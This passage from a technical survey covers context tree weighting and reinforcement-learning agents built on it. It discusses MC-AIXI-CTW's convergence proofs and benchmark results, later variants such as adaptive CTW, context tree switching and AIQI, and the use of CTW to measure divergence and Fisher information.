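Planning also changes the counts. A simulated percept updates the trees as a real one would, because the agent would have learned from it by that point in the simulated future. After each simulation, the program restores the trees by going through the simulated bits in reverse and undoing the update at each affected node. This takes about as long as making the updates, and neither step takes longer as the agent gets older. In Pacman, one percept changes about 2,600 nodes, so a four-cycle simulation changes about 10,400 and then changes them back.

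The KT estimator never gives any outcome probability zero, so a simulator that samples from it can generate a wrong bit even when every past outcome was the same. The following arithmetic concerns a single node and is not a result from the 2011 paper. After 49 identical outcomes, the KT rule still gives the other bit a probability of 0.5/50, or 1 per cent. If this applies to each bit of an 8-bit percept, about 8 per cent of simulated percepts contain at least one wrong bit. With 24 bits per percept and four cycles, 62 per cent of simulations would contain an error. The errors can be large, because the encoding writes rewards as ordinary binary integers, so a wrong leading bit in an 8-bit reward changes it by 128. The error probability per bit falls only in roughly inverse proportion to the number of observations, so after 999 identical outcomes the 8-bit figure is 0.4 per cent. CTW's actual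 predictions average over many nodes, so these numbers illustrate the size of the effect but are not measurements of the agent.

### Convergence and a gap in the proof

The agent's guarantees concern stationary n-Markov environments, in which the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the current action and the last n cycles, and the dependence never changes. If the trees are deep enough to cover those cycles, CTW's redundancy theorem carries over. Veness and colleagues take the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities and add up its expected value over b cycles. The total is at most

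B = c(M) + Σⱼ |Sⱼ| γ(b/|Sⱼ|),

where Sⱼ is the true tree for percept bit j, |Sⱼ| is its number of leaves and γ is the function from the redundancy theorem. The total therefore grows as O(log b), and the average per cycle falls towards zero as O(log b / b).

For the source with contexts 00, 10 and 1 in the previous section, treated as an environment with one-bit percepts and no actions, B is 25.6 bits after 10,000 cycles. Converting to natural-logarithm units gives a limit of 17.7 on the total squared error, so the typical error in the predicted probability is at most about 0.03. For AIXI in a computable environment μ, the limit is K(μ) ln 2, which does not grow with the number of cycles because AIXI's class contains the environment with its exact parameters, while CTW has to keep estimating them.

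A second theorem uses the bound on prediction errors to bound errors in value, the expected reward over the next H cycles. For any fixed policy, or way of choosing actions, the squared errors in value sum to at most 2H³r²B, where r is the largest possible reward. This sum also grows as O(log b). The factor H³ makes the bound loose for short runs. When rewards are non-negative, each squared error is at most (Hr)², so the theorem gives no tighter bound until b exceeds 2HB, which is 2,400 cycles when H = 12 and B = 100.

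An agent can satisfy both theorems and still act badly, because it may predict the results of a poor routine perfectly without ever finding out what else it could do. Veness and colleagues rely on a third theorem for long-run optimality. It applies to environments that are also ergodic, which roughly means that no mistake is permanent. If an agent plans to the end of its life using a mixture over a countable set of such environments, its average reward approaches the best possible as its lifespan increases.

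FAC-CTW does not meet the condition that the set be countable, because each KT estimator averages over every θ between 0 and 1. The paper admits that its argument "isn't completely rigorous" for this reason. It proposes replacing each KT estimator with a mixture over a fine grid of values of θ, and treating the KT rule in ordinary computer arithmetic as an approximation to that mixture. This is plausible, but the paper does not discuss what happens if the true θ lies between two points of a fixed grid. The predictor then loses a small constant amount on every bit, so the redundancy eventually grows in proportion to b and the logarithmic bound no longer holds.

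The theorem also assumes an agent that plans to the end of its life, whereas the tested program plans between two and twelve cycles ahead. In principle, a Bayesian planner explores without added randomness whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. With such a short horizon, that reward often comes too late to be included in the plan, so the program also takes random actions with a probability that shrinks over time. In Pacman, this probability starts near 1 and is still 37 per cent after 100,000 cycles.

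### Nine test environments

The agent received no rules for any of the nine environments, most of which hide part of their state. In Tiger, for example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. The reward is 10 for finding the gold and −100 for finding the tiger. Extended Tiger adds a chair and raises the reward for the gold to 30. The agent must sit to listen usefully and stand to open a door. In the 4 × 4 grid every observation is the same, so the agent must work out where it is from its own moves. The opponent in biased rock-paper-scissors repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random.

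Veness and colleagues compared the agent with U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum introduced in 1996, grows a single suffix tree and splits a leaf when a statistical test shows that different histories at that leaf lead to different rewards. Active-LZ combines a predictor from the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods with dynamic programming. The experimenters first let each agent learn with exploration switched on, then switched it off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles.

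MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat Active-LZ and U-Tree in every comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not run on noughts and crosses because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well in most environments, but its statistical tests were so slow that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days of training. U-Tree had no public reference program, so the experimenters wrote their own and tuned it for each environment, which means the comparison depends partly on their choices.

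The table gives the resources that MC-AIXI-CTW needed for near-optimal play. Its last two columns compare ρUCT with a simpler planner that chooses the first action by averaging many simulations and picks every later action at random.

| Environment | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle, ρUCT | Reward per cycle, simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
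| 1d-maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

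The agent needed by far the most experience in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. The opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, so the agent can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average, which is hard to detect because the cards are random.

In Extended Tiger, the simple planner's score of −0.97 is close to what an agent would get by listening forever. The planner's simulations choose later actions at random, so they seldom include the rewarding sequence of listening, standing up and opening the right door. In the other environments the two planners score almost the same, except for a modest gap in rock-paper-scissors. Veness and colleagues conclude that an accurate model matters more than planning over several steps in most of their test environments. The results are therefore stronger evidence that CTW learns well than that ρUCT plans well.

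The single-tree agent of 2010 needed a million cycles for rock-paper-scissors and 50,000 for the cheese maze, compared with 10,000 and 2,500 in the table. Separate trees may explain some of the difference, but the search settings also changed, and the 2011 paper calls FAC-CTW only "slightly better" in some cases. Search still took so much computing time that Kim and Lee (2026) shortened the runs when they reran the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*.

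### Pacman and the claim of generality

The ninth environment is a Pacman game with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent does not see the maze. Its sixteen observation bits encode the adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in a direct line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. The best possible score is unknown, and Veness and colleagues report results only for their own agent. The agent's reward rose with experience and with the number of simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

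The 2010 paper concludes that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". Pacman is a good test of this claim. The context depth was 96 bits and each cycle took 26, so the trees used less than four cycles of history. If the agent passed food five moves ago, the context has no record of it. This may also explain the behaviour in corridors, where several consecutive uneventful moves leave nothing in the context to distinguish one place from another. The 2010 agent had 64 bits of context, or about two and a half cycles, and searched eight cycles ahead instead of four. In noughts and crosses a similarly short memory does no harm, because every observation shows the whole board.

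A deeper tree would cover more history, but it would have to branch on all the intervening bits, including rewards, and each extra context needs its own data. The experimenters also chose the context depth, search horizon and exploration schedule separately for each environment. The claim of generality holds in the sense that one learning algorithm handled nine unfamiliar tasks, but the agent can model a far smaller class of environments than AIXI can.

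The first limitation Veness and colleagues name is the agent's restricted model class. They expect the agent to do poorly in environments that no suffix tree of bounded depth predicts well, and to need prohibitive amounts of experience in those that only a large tree predicts well. They consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. The second limitation is exploration, since the full Bayesian solution is intractable at any useful horizon and random actions may not be good enough in harder environments. For the first problem, they suggest replacing the most recent D bits with the answers to D yes-or-no questions about the history. CTW's recursion works just as well with these answers, and a question could be about an event a hundred cycles ago, but someone would still have to choose the questions.

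## Changes to the estimator and new agents, 2011 to 2026

The KT estimator gives the oldest bit in a sequence the same weight as the newest. This is right for a source whose θ never changes, but it makes the estimator slow to adjust when θ does change. After 1,000 zeros, it must see 1,000 ones before it assigns a probability of one half to the next bit being a 1. CTW has the same problem at every node of its context tree.

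### Letting old counts fade

*Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (O'Neill, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) changes only how the counts are updated. When a bit arrives at a node, the program adds one to the matching count as before, then multiplies both of the node's counts by 1 − λ, where λ is small. The prediction is still (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1), and the recursion that combines the nodes stays the same. The change therefore needs no extra memory and hardly any extra time.

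With λ = 0.01, the sum of the two counts never exceeds 99. After a long run of zeros, 69 ones are enough to raise the probability of a 1 to one half. But on a constant sequence, the estimator always gives the other bit a probability of at least 0.5 per cent, which adds about 7,200 bits to the code length over a million bits. The ordinary KT estimator encodes the same sequence in 10.8 bits. With a fixed λ, the KT redundancy bound of (1/2) log₂ n + 1 bits no longer holds.

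O'Neill and colleagues therefore also tried rates that fall over time. In the version that compressed best overall, λ is 0.1 × k^(−0.33), where k is the number of times the context has occurred. A node's estimate then reflects the equivalent of about 100 observations after 1,000 visits and about 950 after a million. The table gives the percentage of space that this version and ordinary CTW saved, with contexts of up to 28 bits.

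| File | CTW | Adaptive CTW |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical word list (english.dic) | 65.18 | 76.67 |
| Excel spreadsheet (kennedy.xls) | 75.15 | 83.36 |
| Bibliography from the Calgary corpus (bib) | 69.18 | 68.11 |
| Calgary corpus, all files joined | 66.11 | 67.40 |
| Highly repetitive file (abac) | 99.98 | 99.59 |
| Gauntlet benchmark, all files joined | 86.77 | 87.49 |

An alphabetical word list suits the adaptive version because the list's statistics drift from one letter to the next. On the Calgary corpus, ordinary CTW did better on 14 of the 18 files, though never by more than 1.1 percentage points. The Gauntlet benchmark is the clearest test of adaptation. Ordinary CTW did better on every separate file but worse on the files joined together, so the adaptive version's gain must come from adjusting faster where one file ends and another begins. Small differences in the table can be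 large in relative terms. On the repetitive file abac, the adaptive version's output is about twenty times as large as CTW's, although both are tiny.

O'Neill and colleagues also cite O'Neill's 2010 honours thesis, which found that fading counts can improve a Monte Carlo AIXI agent. One plausible reason is that an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. If the context omits part of the environment's state, as it did in Pacman, the same context can correspond to a different state once the agent spends its time in other places.

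### Switching between trees

Even if a source's parameters never change, a small tree often predicts better at first and a larger one later. In CTW, each tree's share of the mixture depends on its predictions for the whole sequence so far. If the small tree has built up a lead of 30 bits, the larger tree has to make up all 30 before it dominates the mixture.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, mix over sequences of trees instead, so that the model can change partway through. Each node above the maximum depth stores two weights, k for its own KT estimator and s for its children. Both start at 1/2. Suppose the KT estimator gives the new bit probability p and the children give it probability z. The program then computes

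- weighted probability W = kp + sz;
- new k = (1 − α)kp + αsz;
- new s = (1 − α)sz + αkp.

If α were 0, k would be half the KT probability of all the bits so far and s would be half the product of the children's probabilities, so W would be the same as in the 1995 algorithm. A positive α moves a little weight from each option to the other at every step. Veness and colleagues set α to 1/n, where n is the position in the whole sequence. At n = 1,000, each option keeps at least a thousandth of the node's weight. If the children's predictions have used 30 more bits than the node's KT estimator, they need to gain only about 10 bits before the two options have equal weight. Basing α on the number of visits to the node compressed poorly, although it seemed more natural.

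The new mixture covers many more models, and its update takes the same time as the old one, up to a constant factor. But for a tree S of depth d(S), the redundancy bound after n bits is larger by (d(S) + 1) log₂ n bits. For the source with contexts 00, 10 and 1, the bound after 10,000 bits is 67.4 bits instead of 27.6.

On the Calgary corpus, with contexts of up to 48 bits and no other refinements, switching gave shorter compressed files in 14 of 18 cases. The largest gain was on the file trans, from 2.09 to 1.95 bits per byte, and the largest loss was on obj1, from 4.63 to 4.70.

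Veness and colleagues also compared a refined version with the best CTW program from the Eindhoven group. Averaged over the corpus by file size, the switching program used 1.93 bits per byte and the CTW program used 1.99. This comparison does not isolate the effect of switching, because the programs differ in several other ways. Both reduce old KT counts, but by different methods. The switching program multiplies them by 0.98 at every update, which limits a node to the equivalent of 49 observations, and the Eindhoven program halves them from time to time. Switching alone would not reduce the counts, because it changes only which nodes the predictor relies on.

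### Adjustable weights

Other researchers kept CTW's arithmetic and changed the assumptions it starts from. Kontoyiannis (2023), in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees*, treats the weights of the trees as a prior distribution, meaning their probabilities before any data arrive. The recursion at each node becomes

W(s) = β P(s) + (1 − β) × (product of the children's weighted probabilities),

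where P(s) is the KT probability and β can be any number between 0 and 1. The 1995 method has β = 1/2. A β of 0.9 favours small trees more strongly. It reduces the model cost of the bare root from 1 bit to 0.15 and, at depth 3, raises that of the tree {00, 10, 1} from 5 bits to 7.1. Kontoyiannis proves that the choice of β affects the redundancy bound only by a constant, so on a long sequence any fixed value does about equally well.

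In this reading, CTW also gives each tree's posterior probability, which is the tree's share of the root's probability. In the seven-bit example from 1995, it is 2/95 for the true tree and 40/95 for the bare root. Replacing the sum in the recursion with a maximum finds the most probable tree. As the sequence grows, the posterior concentrates on the true tree.

Kontoyiannis's framework keeps the KT estimator fixed. *bacontrees* (Freguglia and Paulichen, 2026) presents a package for the statistical language R that makes it adjustable. The user chooses the Dirichlet parameter, which is the number added to each count. Setting it to 1, for example, puts Laplace's rule at every node. The user can also choose any rule that assigns a weight to each node, and a tree's prior probability is proportional to the product of its leaves' weights.

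To recover the 1995 algorithm, the user needs a binary alphabet, a Dirichlet parameter of 1/2, and leaf weights of 1/2 at the maximum depth and 1/4 anywhere above it. These leaf weights give each tree the same prior probability as the single 1/2 in the CTW recursion. Suppose a tree has A leaves above the maximum depth and L leaves at it. Its description length in CTW is (A + L − 1) + A bits, so its weight is 2^(1 − 2A − L), which equals 2 × (1/4)ᴬ × (1/2)ᴸ. The factor of 2 is the same for every tree, so it disappears when the program scales the probabilities to add up to 1.

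Freguglia and Paulichen checked the result on a simulated sequence of 500 bits with a maximum depth of 4. Their program and an older R package, BCT, gave the same log probability, −292.893 (a code length of 422.6 bits), and the same most probable tree.

### AIQI: predicting the return

MC-AIXI-CTW predicts percepts and searches through simulated futures to choose an action. Kim and Lee's 2026 agent, AIQI-CTW, instead uses ordinary CTW to predict directly how much reward it will collect after each action. It then picks the action with the highest expected total, so it needs neither simulations nor a search tree.

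AIQI stands for "Universal AI with Q-Induction". In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the expected return after an action, and the return is a sum of future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. AIQI rounds the return over the next H cycles down to one of M levels. For each possible action, a predictor assigns a probability to every level. The agent takes the action with the highest expected level, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

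The agent learns the return for a cycle only H cycles later. Kim and Lee handle this delay by rotating through N separate predictors, where N is at least H. If H and N are both 4, then at cycle 21 the agent uses the predictor whose history includes the returns for cycles 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. The last of these depends on the rewards from cycles 17 to 20, which the agent already has. AIQI-CTW has a context tree for each predictor and updates its counts only on the bits that encode returns, just as the 2011 agent updated its counts only on percept bits. The drawback of rotation is that each tree learns from only one return in every N.

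Earlier agents used parts of this approach. *Compress and Control*, a 2015 method by Veness and others, also predicts returns, but its analysis covers only environments whose state the agent can fully observe. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns models of its own behaviour and of the environment and uses both to estimate each action's value, whereas AIQI does not use an environment model.

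### What Kim and Lee prove

The main theorem concerns the ideal AIQI, whose predictors need not be computable. With probability 1, this agent's expected return eventually stays within ε of the best possible from the same history. Returns range from 0 to 1, and ε can be as small as one likes if the other settings are strict enough. AIXI does not meet this standard in general. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent does when ε is below 1/4.

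The proof needs the random actions because they keep the agent trying every action, so its predictions become accurate even for actions it would not normally choose. The agent then loses little at any single step by following those predictions. Kim and Lee bound the total loss by adding up these single-step losses over several future cycles and discounting whatever remains after that.

The theorem has one demanding condition, called a grain of truth. Each predictor must be a mixture that includes the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictors, so the condition is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device.

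AIQI-CTW has no such oracle. Its predictors average over suffix trees of bounded depth, but its behaviour depends on counts collected over its whole life, so the mixture will rarely contain the true return probabilities. The experimental settings are also far from those in the theorem. If ε is 0.1 and each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the theorem requires at least 1,000 return levels, a horizon of 66 cycles and 104 predictors in rotation. In the experiments, AIQI-CTW had 9 or 13 return levels and 2 to 12 predictors.

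AIQI-CTW also uses KT counts that do not fade, so returns from early in a run, which reflect mostly random play, keep their full weight after the agent has learned to play well. In Kim and Lee's experiments, the probability of a random action takes about 46,000 cycles to fall from near 100 per cent to its minimum of 1 per cent. Fading counts might therefore suit AIQI-CTW better than they suit a predictor of percepts, but the experiments use the ordinary KT rule.

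Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour. In an example that fits their construction, each episode lasts four cycles and gives a reward of 1 if the player chooses action A all four times, 0.2 if the first action is not A, and 0 if the player starts with A and later deviates. The other agent completes the sequence in only a tenth of the episodes that it starts with A. The average reward after starting with A is therefore 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so AIQI avoids starting with A however much of this data it receives. AIXI models the rules of the game separately from the other agent's habits, so it can learn from the same data that choosing A four times gives a reward of 1.

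### A comparison on three tasks

Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, and ran each experiment with eight random seeds. They plotted a running average of the reward against computing time and against the number of cycles. AIQI-CTW did better on all three tasks within the time allowed.

Much of AIQI-CTW's advantage comes from using less computation per decision. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW runs 200 simulations of four rounds each before every move, sampling 800 percepts. AIQI-CTW computes 27 probabilities, one for each of nine return levels under each of three actions. Both programs build on the same public code, pyaixi, so a difference in programming quality is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

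Limits on computing time restricted MC-AIXI-CTW much more than AIQI-CTW. MC-AIXI-CTW learned for 5,000 cycles and stopped after 10,000, while AIQI-CTW learned for 100,000. The table compares MC-AIXI-CTW's allotted cycles with what the 2011 agent needed for near-optimal play.

| Environment | Total cycles, 2026 | Simulations per move, 2026 | Cycles needed, 2011 | Simulations per move, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
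| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 10,000 | 200 | 5,000,000 | 250 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 10,000 | 40 | 25,000 | 500 |

MC-AIXI-CTW played 1/500 as many rounds of Kuhn poker as it had needed in 2011. In the grid, it had to plan 12 cycles ahead with 40 simulations, which allow only about ten trials of each of the four moves. In rock-paper-scissors, it was still choosing 95 per cent of its actions at random at the end of its learning period, because its exploration rate fell ten times more slowly per cycle than AIQI-CTW's.

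Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result is good evidence that AIQI-CTW earns more reward when computing time is scarce and experience is easy to get, as in a fast simulator, but weak evidence about which agent learns more from the same experience or eventually plays better. A fairer test of those questions would give both agents the 2011 budgets.

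### CTW as a measuring instrument

Two papers from 2026 use CTW outside agents, to measure how much two sources of data differ. A coder trained on one source needs extra bits to encode data from another, and their number estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, apply this to diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it in parallel. Researchers usually score such models by how predictable their output is to an older language model, GPT-2, with lower scores being better. Franca and Tong showed that this score is easy to game. A program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens (words or parts of words) scored 19.6, while Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7.

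Their alternative trains one CTW coder on real text and another on generated text, then measures how many extra bits per byte each needs for the other's kind of text. Plaid scored 0.080 and the repeated list 3.972. The measure detects disorder over longer distances less well. A generator that draws common tokens at random and then repeats the whole draw scored 0.479, close to the 0.456 of the trained model CoBit-M. CoBit-M's samples are unusually similar to one another, which explains part of its poor score, but the result also suggests that a byte-level coder mostly measures spelling and word frequency.

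Franca and Tong recommend the CTW score as one measure among several. Its advantage is that it does not depend on a neural network's representation of the text. For measures that do depend on one, they found that changing the network moved one model from second place to ninth, while changing the formula made little difference. The CTW score comes from counts that anyone can inspect, and the recursion computes the average over all trees exactly, without random initialisation or sampling.

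Shi and Rojas (2026) need this precision in *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* because they measure very small differences. Fisher information describes how strongly a process's output depends on its parameters, and so how accurately anyone could estimate those parameters from data. Computing it usually requires a formula for the probability of each output, which many simulators do not provide. But for a small change ε in a single parameter, the divergence per symbol is about ε²/2 times the Fisher information, so they can estimate the Fisher information from the divergence instead.

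The method has four steps:

1. Simulate a reference sequence with the original parameter and record its CTW code length.
2. Simulate a second sequence with the parameter changed by ε, and train another CTW predictor on it.
3. Freeze that predictor's counts and use it to score the reference sequence. If the counts kept changing, the predictor would adapt to the reference and hide part of the difference.
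4. Subtract the first code length from the second, divide by the number of symbols, and multiply by 2/ε².

For a process with several parameters, the program repeats this in different directions and fits a matrix to the results.

A fair coin shows why ε should be neither too large nor too small. Its Fisher information is 4 in natural-logarithm units. Changing θ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a true divergence of 0.0204 per toss, which leads to an estimate of 4.08. Changing θ to only 0.51 would reduce the approximation error, but it would also shrink the divergence to 0.0002. After 10,000 tosses, the KT estimator's own redundancy is about 0.0005 per toss, more than twice that divergence. With the best choice of ε, the average error in Shi and Rojas's basic method shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

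CTW was chosen over neural estimators because its guarantees hold for finite samples of data with memory. The user must set the maximum depth at least as high as the source's true memory, but a larger value does not worsen the error bound. The KT rule adds one half to each count, which can cause false percepts in an agent's simulations. Here the addition is useful because it prevents a frozen predictor from giving the reference sequence an infinite code length. The theory covers only sources with finite memory, but in the experiments the estimates stayed accurate for a source with hidden states and no finite memory length.
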